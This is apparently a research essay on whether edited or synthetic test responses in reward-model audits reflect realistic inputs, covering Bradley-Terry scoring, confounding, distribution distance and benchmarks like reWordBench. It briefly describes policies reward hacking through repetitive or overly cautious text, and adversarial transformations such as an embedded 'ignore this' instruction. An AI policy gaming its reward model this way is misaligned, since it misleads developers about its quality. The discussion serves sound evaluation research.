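# Do perturbation-based audits of reward models measure behaviour on realistic inputs?

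## Reward models and how editing responses is used to audit them

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score. Developers train it to predict which responses people prefer, then use its scores in place of human judgment where asking a person each time would be too slow or expensive. They do this mostly in the later stages of building a chatbot, using the scores to further train the policy, which is the language model that writes the responses, or to choose among its drafts.

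Researchers audit reward models to find out what the scores depend on, because the scores shape what users read. In a perturbation audit, a common test, they change a response or build one artificially and measure how the score changes. However, the resulting text may be unlike anything the reward model scores in ordinary use. If so, the change in score may be little evidence of how the model behaves on realistic inputs.

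### Training on pairs

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which an annotator (a person or another language model) sees one prompt with two responses and marks the better one. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen response need not be correct or even good, only better than the other. Developers then take an existing language model, add a small output layer that produces one number per response, and train the whole model to give the chosen response the higher number.

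The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It gives each item a hidden strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. With each strength written as *e* raised to the item's score *r*, the chance that an annotator prefers response A to response B for prompt *x* is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

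Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The gap is 1, so the formula predicts that annotators choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 would give 95%. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the annotator's actual choice. Here it is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Training lowers the average penalty over many thousands of such pairs.

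The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1, and no amount of comparison data could distinguish the two cases. Because each comparison involves a single prompt, comparisons fix the reward only up to a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Reward Bias Substitution*). A 3 for a poem and a 1 for some tax advice therefore do not mean that the poem is better. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of the special difficulties of explaining reward models, since most explanation methods assume that the output means something by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on fresh pairs, its calibration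 and its downstream effects, and not reading a raw score as an absolute utility. An auditor can therefore meaningfully compare scores only between responses to the same prompt.

### Two uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually add a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting too far from the starting model. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result that, at the optimum, the probability of each response is its probability under the starting model multiplied by *e* to the power of score over β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 0.5, if one response scores a point higher than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 7.4. Adding a constant to all the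 scores for one prompt has no effect after rescaling, so here too only differences between scores matter.

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. In rejection sampling, developers also fine-tune the policy on the selected responses. Lambert describes a variant that pools the responses to all prompts and keeps the highest scores overall. In a five-prompt example, it selects two responses to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best score is 0.6. This looks risky if the reward model was trained only on pairwise comparisons, because adding 0.5 to every score for the fifth prompt would put one of its responses at the top of the pool without changing any predicted preference between responses to the same prompt.

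Best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning have slightly different requirements for a reward model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that for downstream optimisation a reward model only has to rank responses correctly. This is true of best-of-N on a single prompt, where the top response wins whether it leads by 0.01 or 5. It is less true of reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where the size of the lead determines how strongly training favours the higher-scoring response. Lamparth and colleagues note that two reward models with identical rankings can produce different policies. An audit that reports only how often a preference flips may therefore be enough for best-of-N but omit information that matters for reinforcement learning.

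### Why auditors edit

Reward models learn unintended biases during training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured five high-quality reward models and found that problems with length, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and overconfidence persist despite earlier work on them. They also found new biases towards the styles of particular language models and the order of answers. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, report that a leading open reward model often mistakenly favours responses with redundant spacing or hallucinated content. Either use of the score can carry such biases into the text people read. For instance, best-of-N with a length-biased reward model will select long-winded drafts too often.

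An attribute is a describable property of a response, such as length, list formatting or flattery. The auditor wants to know how the score depends on one attribute. The obvious method is to collect natural responses without editing them, label which ones have the attribute, and calculate the difference between the two groups' average scores. But as Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) explain in *RATE*, if the attribute is sentiment and the negative responses also tend to have more typos and sloppier formatting, this difference mixes the effect of sentiment with the effect of typos and formatting.

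To see how large the error can get, suppose a reward model's score doesn't depend on sentiment but drops by two points for sloppy typing. Suppose also that 60% of the negative responses are sloppy and 10% of the positive ones. Sloppiness then lowers the negative group's average by 1.2 points and the positive group's by 0.2, so the auditor concludes that positive sentiment raises the score by one point, when it has no effect. Statisticians call this confounding, and a larger sample of the same kind would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

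Reber and colleagues produced the effect on purpose by adding typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel and leaving the others clean. A review's first letter should have almost no influence on its score, yet the plain comparison showed a penalty for opening vowels, which grew as they misspelt more of the words. In a second experiment, they replaced the reward model with a sentiment classifier, because its output should hardly depend on length. They kept the number of reviews at 9,374 and changed only the mix, making a growing share of the long reviews positive. The plain comparison's estimated effect of length changed, although the classifier stayed the same.

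An auditor who knows about the typos can count them and correct for them, but it is harder to correct for correlated attributes that nobody has thought of. Auditors edit responses mainly to address this problem. They make a counterfactual pair, two responses to one prompt that are meant to differ in a single attribute, rather than comparing responses that happen to differ. If the two responses are otherwise identical, the attribute caused the difference in score, even if it usually occurs with other attributes in natural text. The average of these differences is called the average treatment effect. Writing such pairs by hand is slow, so most auditors now use another language model, the rewriter, to write them.

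*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes several original and edited responses with their scores. One prompt is the trick question "Why can cattle fly?" The original response discusses the genus *Bos* and what cattle eat before getting to the point, and scores 0.297. The attribute being tested is whether the response answers the question directly before giving context. The rewriter adds one short sentence at the start saying that cattle cannot fly and leaves the rest unchanged, which raises the score to 3.031. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 2.73 means that the reward model predicts a preference for the edited version about 94% of the time.

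He and colleagues also run the test in reverse. A better response to the same prompt opens with the direct answer and scores 7.062. When the rewriter moves that answer after the explanation, the score falls to 5.750. The more direct version scores higher in both tests, but the first difference is about twice the second. One likely reason is that the first edit also made the response clearer about the facts, since the original contains a muddled remark granting cattle "wings or the ability to fly". The second edit mostly rearranged existing content, so the smaller figure is probably the better estimate of the effect of directness alone.

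Auditors have used such edits to profile whole reward models. Jiang and colleagues had a rewriter alter responses along 15 attributes, from clarity to harmlessness, and counted how often each kind of edit flipped the reward model's preference between two responses. They required the edited text to be grammatical and close to the original, which rules out swapping words at random. They profiled three reward models on a dataset about harmful requests, and one of the three had been trained on that dataset. When edits worsened the preferred response, that model's preference flipped most often for harmlessness and related attributes. Its ranking of the 15 attributes correlated only weakly with the other two models' rankings (0.16 and 0.10), while those two rankings correlated at 0.68 with each other. This is decent evidence that edits can detect a real difference between reward models.

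The same audit also found, oddly, that the reward model scored a refusal of a prompt about betting on dog fights higher after the rewriter had made it disrespectful to the user. This is worth knowing about the reward model, but a well-trained chatbot rarely insults people while refusing their requests, and if the policy never writes rude refusals, the reward model may never have to score one.

### The argument against edited responses

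That doubt generalises into an argument with two premises.

1. The responses in the test differ in distribution from the responses that the reward model scores in use.
2. The reward model behaves differently on the test responses than on those it scores in use.

Conclusion: the audit does not measure the reward model's behaviour in use.

Both premises have to hold. Strange test responses don't distort an audit if the attribute affects the score in the same way on strange and ordinary text. Even if a reward model scores strange text erratically, this doesn't affect an audit that contains none.

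To support the first premise, a critic has to specify a use of the reward model and collect responses from it. The population these responses come from is the reference distribution, which serves as the standard of comparison. Lamparth and colleagues distinguish the audit distribution, the prompts and responses on which someone tests the reward model, from the policy-induced distribution, the responses that a given policy produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy, so the reward model scores different text late in training than it did at the start. Once the critic has samples from both populations, they need to measure how far apart the populations are. A general impression that the edits read oddly is not enough, and neither is the auditor's assurance that they read well. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) test reward models under ten kinds of perturbation, including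 typos in the user's input and stylistic changes to the response, and present them as real-world scenarios. Typos and changes of style certainly occur, but only text from actual use can show whether they occur in the form and at the rate that the test supplies.

An edited response can be unlikely even when each part of it is ordinary. In the edited cattle response, the flat denial is ordinary, and the confused passage about wings is ordinary for a weak model. But a policy that knew enough to open with the denial would rarely go on to write the confused passage.

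Testing the second premise requires measuring the effect of one attribute on one reward model's score twice, once on the test responses and once on responses from use. The two results could differ. Suppose a reward model adds one point for every extra 100 words up to 300 and nothing after that. An auditor who lengthens responses from 100 words to 200 finds an effect of one point. If the policy in use writes between 400 and 600 words, the effect there is zero. The audit's figure is correct for its test responses, which may have been fluent, but it does not apply to the policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point with a statistic they call linear reliance, the weight that each attribute receives in the best straight-line approximation to the score. The weight depends on the distribution of responses as well as on the reward model, so it can change when the distribution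 does. Their statistic describes correlations rather than the effects of edits, and it establishes only that a gap is possible. Experiments are needed to measure the gap for actual reward models and edits.

To support the second premise, the critic has to show that the measured effect changes, and a difference in average score is not enough to show this. Whether such a difference changes the measured effect depends partly on how the auditor builds the pairs. Suppose a reward model scored every edited response three points lower than a natural one. The three points would cancel if the auditor compared edited responses only with one another, but the measured effect would include all three if the auditor compared each edited response with its unedited original.

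How accurately an audit must measure effects depends on what the auditor wants to know. Someone looking for defects may need only the correct sign, or even just one clear case to investigate further. Someone comparing two reward models needs the effects in the correct order, and someone predicting how a policy will turn out also needs their sizes. Prediction requires the largest inference, from scores on responses to the behaviour of a policy trained on those scores. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it is not completely clear how the sensitivity they measure in a reward model translates into the behaviour of a language model aligned to it.

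## What makes a test response realistic, and how to measure it

To judge whether a test response is realistic, an auditor could compare it with any of three obvious reference distributions: the responses in the reward model's training comparisons, the responses the current policy writes, and the responses a policy will write after developers optimise it against the reward model.

### Choosing a reference distribution

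In the simplest pipeline, developers sample the reward model's training responses from the starting policy, as *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes. These responses are therefore an exact match for the current policy's responses only at the first update of reinforcement learning. *From Approximation to Emergence* defines the reward-model generalisation gap as the difference between how well a reward model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's responses. One way to narrow the gap is to collect preference data closer to what the policy writes, as *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) recommends on theoretical grounds.

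The populations can differ even in length. Jiang and colleagues used two public preference datasets: HH-RLHF, where responses usually run to one or a few sentences, and HelpSteer2, where they run to about 800 words. Suppose a developer trains a reward model on HH-RLHF and uses it to score a chatbot that writes long answers. Asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, the chatbot would normally write an 800-word guide with headings, which is a kind of response nearly absent from the training data. It would almost never write "Blot it and put salt on it", though that would be a typical response in the training data.

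A response that declines to recommend any cleaning product in case it is harmful, and repeats the warning for four paragraphs, is rare in both populations. But a policy optimised against this reward model might write such responses all the time. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists excessive caution and repetitive text among the common signs of reward hacking, in which a policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's flaws.

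The right population depends on what the auditor wants to know. For best-of-N, it is the current policy's drafts, because those are the only responses the reward model will score. For reinforcement learning, the auditor also needs the optimised policy's responses, which don't exist yet when the audit is done. It is therefore risky to dismiss a high-scoring test response because the current policy rarely writes it. With a drift penalty of β = 0.5, a seven-point lead in score multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 1.2 million.

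### Impossible, improbable and atypical responses

"Off-distribution" can mean that a response has zero probability under the reference distribution, or a very low one. Language models normally compute probabilities with softmax, a function that never returns exactly zero. Ackermann and colleagues point out that every possible response therefore has some chance of appearing. A response has zero probability only when a hard limit rules it out, such as a cap on length or a sampling rule that discards unlikely words.

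If every response has a non-zero probability of being sampled, importance weighting can in principle correct for a difference between two populations. It weights each response by how much more common it is in the population of interest than in the sample. Ackermann and colleagues use it to retrain reward models for a policy that has moved away from the training data. In practice, a few responses can receive enormous weights and dominate the result, so they shrink the weights, partly by raising them to the power 0.001, which alone turns a weight of one million into about 1.01. A non-zero probability therefore helps little if the correction is too noisy to apply in full.

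Low probability is also an unreliable sign that a response is unrealistic, because any particular long response is extremely improbable. A 200-word answer can be phrased in so many ways that a policy will almost never write the same one twice. The useful measure is the probability of a kind of response, such as a refusal that insults the user.

A response can be too probable to be typical. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, which is about 100 billion times more likely than any particular sequence with 70 heads. But 100 tosses will almost never come up all heads, because vastly more sequences have about 70 heads. Similarly, a response made by choosing the most likely next word every time can be blander or more repetitive than anything the policy normally writes.

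### Whether the attribute could have been different

Causal inference has a condition called overlap for deciding when natural data can support a comparison. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, state it for text as

$$0 < P(A = 1 \mid \text{rest of the text}) < 1$$

where A = 1 means that the text has the attribute. Each value of the attribute must be possible given everything else in the text.

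No text literally satisfies this condition. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, use the example of how an email's politeness affects how quickly it gets a reply. The words of the email settle whether it is polite, so the probability that it is polite, given the full text, is always 0 or 1. They set aside the part of the text that carries only the tone, and condition on the parts that could also affect the reply for other reasons, such as the topic. If we know only that an email is about a late invoice, it could be polite or rude.

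A perturbation audit describes how a reward model scores responses in use only if the test responses overlap with those the policy writes. Without overlap, the audit still produces a number, because a reward model returns a score for any text. But a higher score for rude refusals, for example, has no bearing on a policy that never writes them.

Estimates from natural text are also unreliable when an attribute is very rare in some kind of response. If one in 1,000 such responses contains flattery, the estimate has to give each flattering response a weight of about 1,000. In a sample of 2,000, about two responses would determine the whole estimate for flattering text. Lin and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a fuller representation of the rest of the text predicts the outcome better but also more often reveals whether the attribute is present.

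Auditors who edit responses want to measure the effect of an attribute apart from whatever usually accompanies it, which Lin and colleagues call the isolated effect. To do this, they must combine both values of the attribute with the same surrounding text, even when one of those values seldom occurs with such text. Isolating an attribute therefore conflicts somewhat with keeping the responses realistic, and a better rewriter can't fully remove that conflict.

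One way to ease the tension is to average only over texts that already have the attribute, which Lin and colleagues recommend when overlap is doubtful. For example, an auditor could take naturally flattering responses and remove the flattery. This requires each response to be plausible without flattery, which is usually true. Adding flattery to every response requires them all to be plausible with it, which is a much stronger assumption when flattery is rare.

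### How much error a given distance allows

The total variation distance between two populations is the largest gap between the probabilities that they give to the same event. It runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. Take one population of counterfactual pairs from the audit and another of pairs that could arise in use, and suppose that the score difference within a pair always lies between −B and B. Then

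$$|\text{audit mean} - \text{in-use mean}| \le 2B \times \text{total variation distance}$$

If the distance is 0.1, the two populations share 90% of their probability, and the shared part contributes equally to both means. In the worst case, all of the remaining 10% has a score difference of +B in the audit and −B in use. With B = 5, that shifts the mean by 0.1 × 10 = 1.0, so an audit that found an average effect of 0.8 could have the wrong sign. Reward models usually have no built-in limit on their scores, so the auditor also has to justify B, and a few extreme pairs can invalidate the guarantee.

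A classifier trained to distinguish edited from natural text can give a lower bound on the distance. If it flags 80% of the edited texts and 20% of the natural ones in a fresh test set, half of each kind, its accuracy is 80%. The probability of being flagged then differs by 0.6 between the two populations. The distance is the largest such difference for any event, so it must be at least 0.6. In general, an accuracy of *a* implies a distance of at least 2*a* − 1. A classifier that works on single responses is enough, because populations of pairs are at least as far apart as the responses in them.

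At a distance of 0.6, the bound with B = 5 allows an error of 6 points. Two means between −5 and 5 can differ by at most 10, so the bound is almost uninformative. I expect this to be true for many edited datasets, since a rewriter needs only a few verbal habits to make its text recognisable.

The classifier gives only a lower bound on the distance between the populations, but guaranteeing that the error is small requires an upper bound. If the classifier does no better than chance, the populations may be close, or a better classifier may separate them easily.

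A large distance makes error possible but doesn't guarantee it. If a rewriter always uses curly quotation marks and the policy always uses straight ones, a classifier could tell their responses apart with 100% accuracy, which makes the distance 1, the maximum. But the audit's error would still be zero if the reward model's scores don't depend on the shape of quotation marks and the edits are otherwise realistic. Showing that edited text is easy to spot therefore supports only the first premise of the argument against edited responses.

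### Other measures of realism

A simple alternative is to measure how likely the response is under a language model, ideally the policy itself. Fein and colleagues sum the negative log-probabilities of a response's tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and divide by its length in bytes, which makes the figure comparable between models that split text differently. The result reflects how common the response is in general as well as how well it fits one model, so they subtract the median figure for a panel of other models. An auditor checking whether an edit resembles a specific policy's writing needs a similar comparison, or generic fluent prose will pass as the policy's own.

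The coin example shows why the auditor shouldn't just keep the edits with the highest likelihood. A better rule is to find the range of likelihoods among natural responses to similar prompts and be suspicious of edits outside that range. Filtering by likelihood can also bias the audit, because likelihood may be related to the reward model's score. *Generalization Analogies* (2023), a study of how reward models generalise, found that they typically give higher scores to responses with low perplexity, meaning responses that a language model predicts with high probability.

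An auditor can also measure distance inside the reward model, which has an advantage over comparing raw text. The score is usually a simple function of the model's final internal representation, so differences that have disappeared by that stage, such as the quotation marks above, can't affect it. The total variation bound still holds for pairs of these representations, and the distance there is never larger than the distance between the texts.

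Estimating total variation in thousands of dimensions is impractical, so researchers use cruder distances. Miao and colleagues use the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s - \mu)}$$

where *s* is the representation of a response and *μ* and *Σ* are the mean and covariance of the reference responses. It measures how far a response is from the average in units of the population's own spread. If natural responses vary with a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another, a shift of 5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second. They took responses from the policy before reinforcement learning as the reference, and flagged later responses so distant that fewer than 1% of reference responses should be as far out. The flagged share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as reward hacking set in. Ordinary Euclidean distance and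 cosine distance failed to separate the hacked responses clearly.

This method has two problems when used for audits. First, it worked in a reward model that Miao and colleagues had trained specifically to discard information irrelevant to preferences. In a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and did not reliably match the responses that GPT-4 had identified as hacked. Second, whether a response is an outlier depends on which policy it is compared with. A hacked response is an outlier relative to the starting policy, but it is typical of what the optimised policy writes.

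An auditor with access only to scores has fewer options. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, adapted a detector called the energy score, which for a pair with scores r₁ and r₂ is −log(e^r₁ + e^r₂). They tested it with a reward model scoring translated responses. Given one translated and one original example, the energy score ranked them correctly about 73% of the time, a weak result when guessing would give 50%. A more serious problem is that the energy score partly depends on the arbitrary level of the scores, since adding 3 to both lowers it by 3 without changing any predicted preference.

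Some audits report how much each edit changed the response. Jiang and colleagues counted changed words and also measured semantic distance by comparing numerical representations of meaning. Their edits had an average semantic distance from the originals of 0.07 on HelpSteer2 and 0.36 on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. These figures show that the edits were local, but not that the results were realistic, since deleting a single "not" can make a sensible answer contradict itself, while a complete rewrite can be ordinary.

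Finally, the auditor can mix edited and natural responses and ask people to pick out the edited ones. By the same arithmetic, 65% accuracy on a balanced set implies a distance of at least 0.3. People are good at noticing contradictions and abrupt changes of tone, but worse at noticing that a word occurs twice as often as it should across 1,000 responses, which a classifier will pick up easily. They also need to read samples from the reference population beforehand, or they will judge whether a response is good English rather than whether this policy would write it.

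I would use a classifier and human readers together, and treat the internal distance as a supplement until someone validates it on standard reward models.

### Reward models under distribution shift

LeVine and colleagues found direct evidence that reward models get worse on unfamiliar text. They tested a reward model on English summaries and then on machine translations into French, Spanish and German, averaging the results over the three languages. They measured calibration error, which is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy.

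| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt the reward model's performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did, which is a concern for audits that edit responses. In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted and replaced words at random. As they changed more words, accuracy at first fell faster than confidence, so the reward model was overconfident on mildly damaged responses. On badly scrambled responses, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the originals. If rewriters' edits have similar effects, slightly odd responses could be more misleading than gibberish. But the researchers explicitly decline to claim that random word changes represent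 any real-world shift, and they tested only one reward model, which is now old.

*Generalization Analogies*, from the same year, reported more encouraging results across 69 distribution shifts. Its reward models generalised very well across the extreme shifts, partly because they preferred predictable text, and good responses tended to be more predictable in many domains. The same models often failed on shifts designed to expose specific flaws, such as prompts that offered the model $100 for answering incorrectly. How strange a text looks is evidently a poor guide to whether a reward model will misjudge it.

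More recent results also show losses in accuracy. Miao and colleagues trained standard reward models from four language models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. These were 70–75% accurate on held-out pairs from the same data and 58–60% on HelpSteer, another preference dataset. Some of that drop may not be due to unfamiliar responses. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) also finds losses across preference datasets, and notes that the prompts, response sources and labelling policies all change together, so the losses can't be attributed to any one of them.

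The datasets in that study also differ in how often annotators preferred the longer response, and such a difference can lower a reward model's accuracy without changing how it responds to length. For example, a reward model that scores responses purely by length would be 70% accurate on a dataset where annotators prefer the longer response 70% of the time, and 50% accurate on one where they have no such preference. Adding 100 words would still change its score by the same amount on both, so a length audit on either dataset would give the right answer for the other. Loss of accuracy under distribution shift is therefore a reason to check whether attribute effects have changed, but only weak evidence that they have.

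The most important shift for reinforcement learning is the one the policy itself causes. Ackermann and colleagues show it directly in a toy problem that uses two-dimensional actions instead of text. The reward model's accuracy falls quickly as the policy changes. Their evidence for language models is indirect. Retraining the reward model with importance weights during training raised a small model's win rate on summarisation from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) likewise reports faster training when the reward model keeps adapting to the policy's current responses.

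Ackermann and colleagues improved summarisation by retraining the reward model to make it more accurate and by changing the drift penalty to measure drift from the most recent stage of the policy instead of from the original. In a single-run comparison, the win rate was 59.6% with ordinary training, 67.5% with only the new penalty, and 71.7% with the full method. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore came without retraining the reward model.

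## The kinds of edited and synthetic responses in use

Auditors have tested reward models on text ranging from fragments of computer code to fluent paragraphs with one sentence changed. The main methods, from the strangest test responses to the most ordinary, are scoring single tokens, transforming text by fixed rules, simulating the noise of real use, and having a language model rewrite one attribute at a time. This order is only rough, because a single audit can contain both strange and ordinary text.

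### Single tokens as whole responses

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token response to a prompt. Scores for all responses of any length would fully describe a reward model's behaviour on that prompt, but there are far too many to collect. They had each of ten open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This came to about 128,000 responses for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for models built on Gemma 2. Most of the ten came from the top of RewardBench, a benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

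One three-billion-parameter model gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom" and its lowest, −11.43, to ".assertFalse", a piece of programming code. Its second lowest score, −11.31, went to "homosexuals". A smaller model from the same developer scored "LOVE" highest and gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence. Christian and colleagues suggest that identity groups score low because they appear disproportionately often in unsafe or rejected responses in the preference data.

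Since the prompt asks for one word, some of the test responses are realistic. A chatbot could answer "Freedom" or "Love", so the gap between their scores is relevant to ordinary use. The three-billion-parameter model scored them 3.27 and 2.67, which predicts a preference for "Freedom" about 64% of the time. But the vocabularies also contain word fragments, runs of spaces and control tokens, which no chatbot would give as an answer, and these affect any finding about the vocabulary as a whole. For example, all ten models gave most tokens low scores and a few tokens much higher ones. This may be largely because most tokens make no sense as answers. If so, the pattern is weak evidence of how the models score answers that people would see.

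The finding about identity groups is better supported, because the researchers repeated it with more natural answers. On the website EloEverything, visitors have made 1.8 million choices between pairs of items, drawn from more than 7,000 things, people and concepts on Wikipedia. Christian and colleagues had the reward models score each item's name as an answer for the greatest thing, person or concept ever. "Black people" came about 200th in the visitors' ranking and about 6,600th on average in the models' rankings, so the low scores don't depend on limiting answers to one token. Even so, a policy would rarely name an ethnic group as the greatest thing ever. For most uses, it matters more how a reward model scores a paragraph that happens to mention Black people, which neither test measures.

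The audit also found that common English words tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word is, the pattern held in eight of the ten models when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, but in only two when it asked for the best. If something similar happens with longer responses, an edit that introduces rarer words could lower the score whichever attribute it was meant to change.

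Christian and colleagues also looked for high- and low-scoring responses of more than one token, using a search algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens. On the original prompt, the smaller model gave "\*\* LOVE \*\*" a score of 9.05, 4.5 points more than "LOVE" alone. Chatbots often put asterisks around words to make them bold, so this result might carry over to ordinary text. Longer searches produced text less like ordinary writing. One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the best thing ever?" ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

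Christian and colleagues made one comparison with what language models write, and found that fine-tuned models put much of the probability for the first token of a reply on common words such as "The" and "A". Those words usually begin a sentence, so one-word answers may not be typical even here, although a differently worded prompt might have produced more one-word answers. They acknowledge that the ecological validity of their findings (how well they apply outside the test) "remains uncertain".

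### Rule-based transformations of complete responses

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) starts from RewardBench's pairs of complete responses. It applies 28 transformations to the prompt, the responses or both, each meant to preserve which response is better, and measures how often each reward model still scores the better response higher. Some transformations insert the text into a fixed template, such as ten quotation marks on each side. Others imitate noise, such as typing errors or speech recognition mistakes. The rest target mathematics, code or safety.

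These are some of the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely used reward model with eight billion parameters. An accuracy below 50% is worse than guessing.

| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and responses | 91% | 92% |
| Keyboard typos in 30% of words | 91% | 87% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 91% | 75% |
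| Answer formats exchanged between right and wrong solutions (mathematics) | 95% | 73% |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | 90% | 59% |
| "# bad" after each line of the better code, "# good" after each line of the worse | 93% | 22% |
| The other response's code added at the end, where it never runs | 93% | 15% |

The two largest losses come from text that a policy would almost never write. Programmers don't label each line of correct code "bad", so a language model trained on their code is unlikely to. As a control, Wu and colleagues added "# bad" to every line of both responses. This model's accuracy stayed at 93%, so the comments lowered accuracy only when they differed between the responses. This is good evidence that the word affects the score, but it doesn't show how often that would cause a mistake in practice.

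The change of format in mathematics is very different because it produces responses that a policy could easily write. In RewardBench, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box and every incorrect one puts it under the heading "# Answer". Swapping the formats puts the wrong answer in a box and the right answer under the heading. The model's accuracy still fell by more than 20 points, which makes this one of the more worrying results in the benchmark.

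Wu and colleagues nearly always transform both responses in the same way, which affects which faults they can find. For example, if a reward model gives a bonus for extra spaces, the bonus cancels when both responses have them. Adding spaces around punctuation changed accuracy by at most two points in all ten reward models they tested, but this doesn't rule out the bias towards redundant spacing that Wang and colleagues found in a leading reward model. Adding ten quotation marks might also change the scores a great deal without changing the ranking. Wu and colleagues confirm that some transformations changed the raw scores drastically but had little effect on accuracy.

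The transformations also changed how the models ranked. Of the seven that output a score directly, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost first place under 18 of the 28 transformations. Which model looks best for a given use therefore depends on which transformations most resemble that use.

Wu and colleagues describe ten of the transformations as naturalistic. They say such changes might occur when users dictate their questions, when software that reads scanned pages confuses similar characters, or when people make typing errors. For three of the ten (word deletion, translation into Spanish and back, and conversion to speech and back), they required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the new text and the original, measured by a model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They also read samples to check that the results were reasonable.

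Those reasons apply better to prompts than to responses. A user may mistype a question, but a policy generates its answer directly as text, without a keyboard or scanner to introduce errors. A chatbot would be unlikely to write "Dolphin anw shark", one of the benchmark's examples. Such errors are more plausible when a developer uses a reward model to grade text written by people, though typos in 30% of words would be unusual even then.

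The paraphrases are probably the most realistic of the ten. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a capable language model, wrote them with instructions to keep the style and the exact meaning. They lowered the accuracy of most of the reward models by 8 to 16 points, and for nearly all of the models this drop was larger than the one from keyboard typos. Some of the drop may not reflect a flaw in the reward models. If one response is better because of a precise phrase, a paraphrase can blur the difference, and scoring the two responses more equally would then be correct. The researchers checked only a small sample by hand.

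They then used paraphrases to train a more robust reward model. For each response *y* to a prompt *x*, they had a human rating *s* and a paraphrase *ỹ*, and trained the model to minimise

$$(r(x,y)-s)^2+\alpha\,(r(x,y)-r(x,\tilde{y}))^2$$

The left-hand term keeps the score close to the human rating. The right-hand term penalises any difference between the scores of the response and its paraphrase, and α sets the size of the penalty. On ordinary chat prompts, the accuracy of a model trained without the penalty fell from 93.6% to 78.3% under the transformations. With α at 10, accuracy fell from 90.5% to 82.6%, so the model trained with the penalty was slightly worse on the original pairs and better on the transformed ones. On safety prompts, it was worse on both.

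Training on paraphrases also helped with very different transformations. In one, the prompt opens with a copy of the better response and an instruction to ignore it. This transformation lowered accuracy from 85.5% to 28.2% without the penalty, but only from 80.2% to 72.0% with the penalty at α = 20. This suggests that the failures share some cause, and that even a strange transformation can reveal a weakness that more ordinary text also exposes.

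The researchers also tested the model on a policy's own drafts. They used best-of-N sampling with 64 drafts per prompt, and in a separate test they fine-tuned the policy on the selected drafts. Language models acting as judges preferred the robust model's results to the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. One judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the training paraphrases, which might have biased it. However, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a judge from another developer, also found a consistent advantage for the robust model. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the win rates were 58%, 57% and 52% in three settings, each with 100 to 250 pairs, which is too few to distinguish 52% from an even split.

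This is the best evidence that the benchmark measures something relevant to ordinary responses, since the 64 drafts were unedited. The evidence is much stronger for paraphrases than for the other transformations, because Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases. The experiment doesn't show whether a reward model that is robust to look-alike letters would also choose better drafts.

### Simulated real-world conditions

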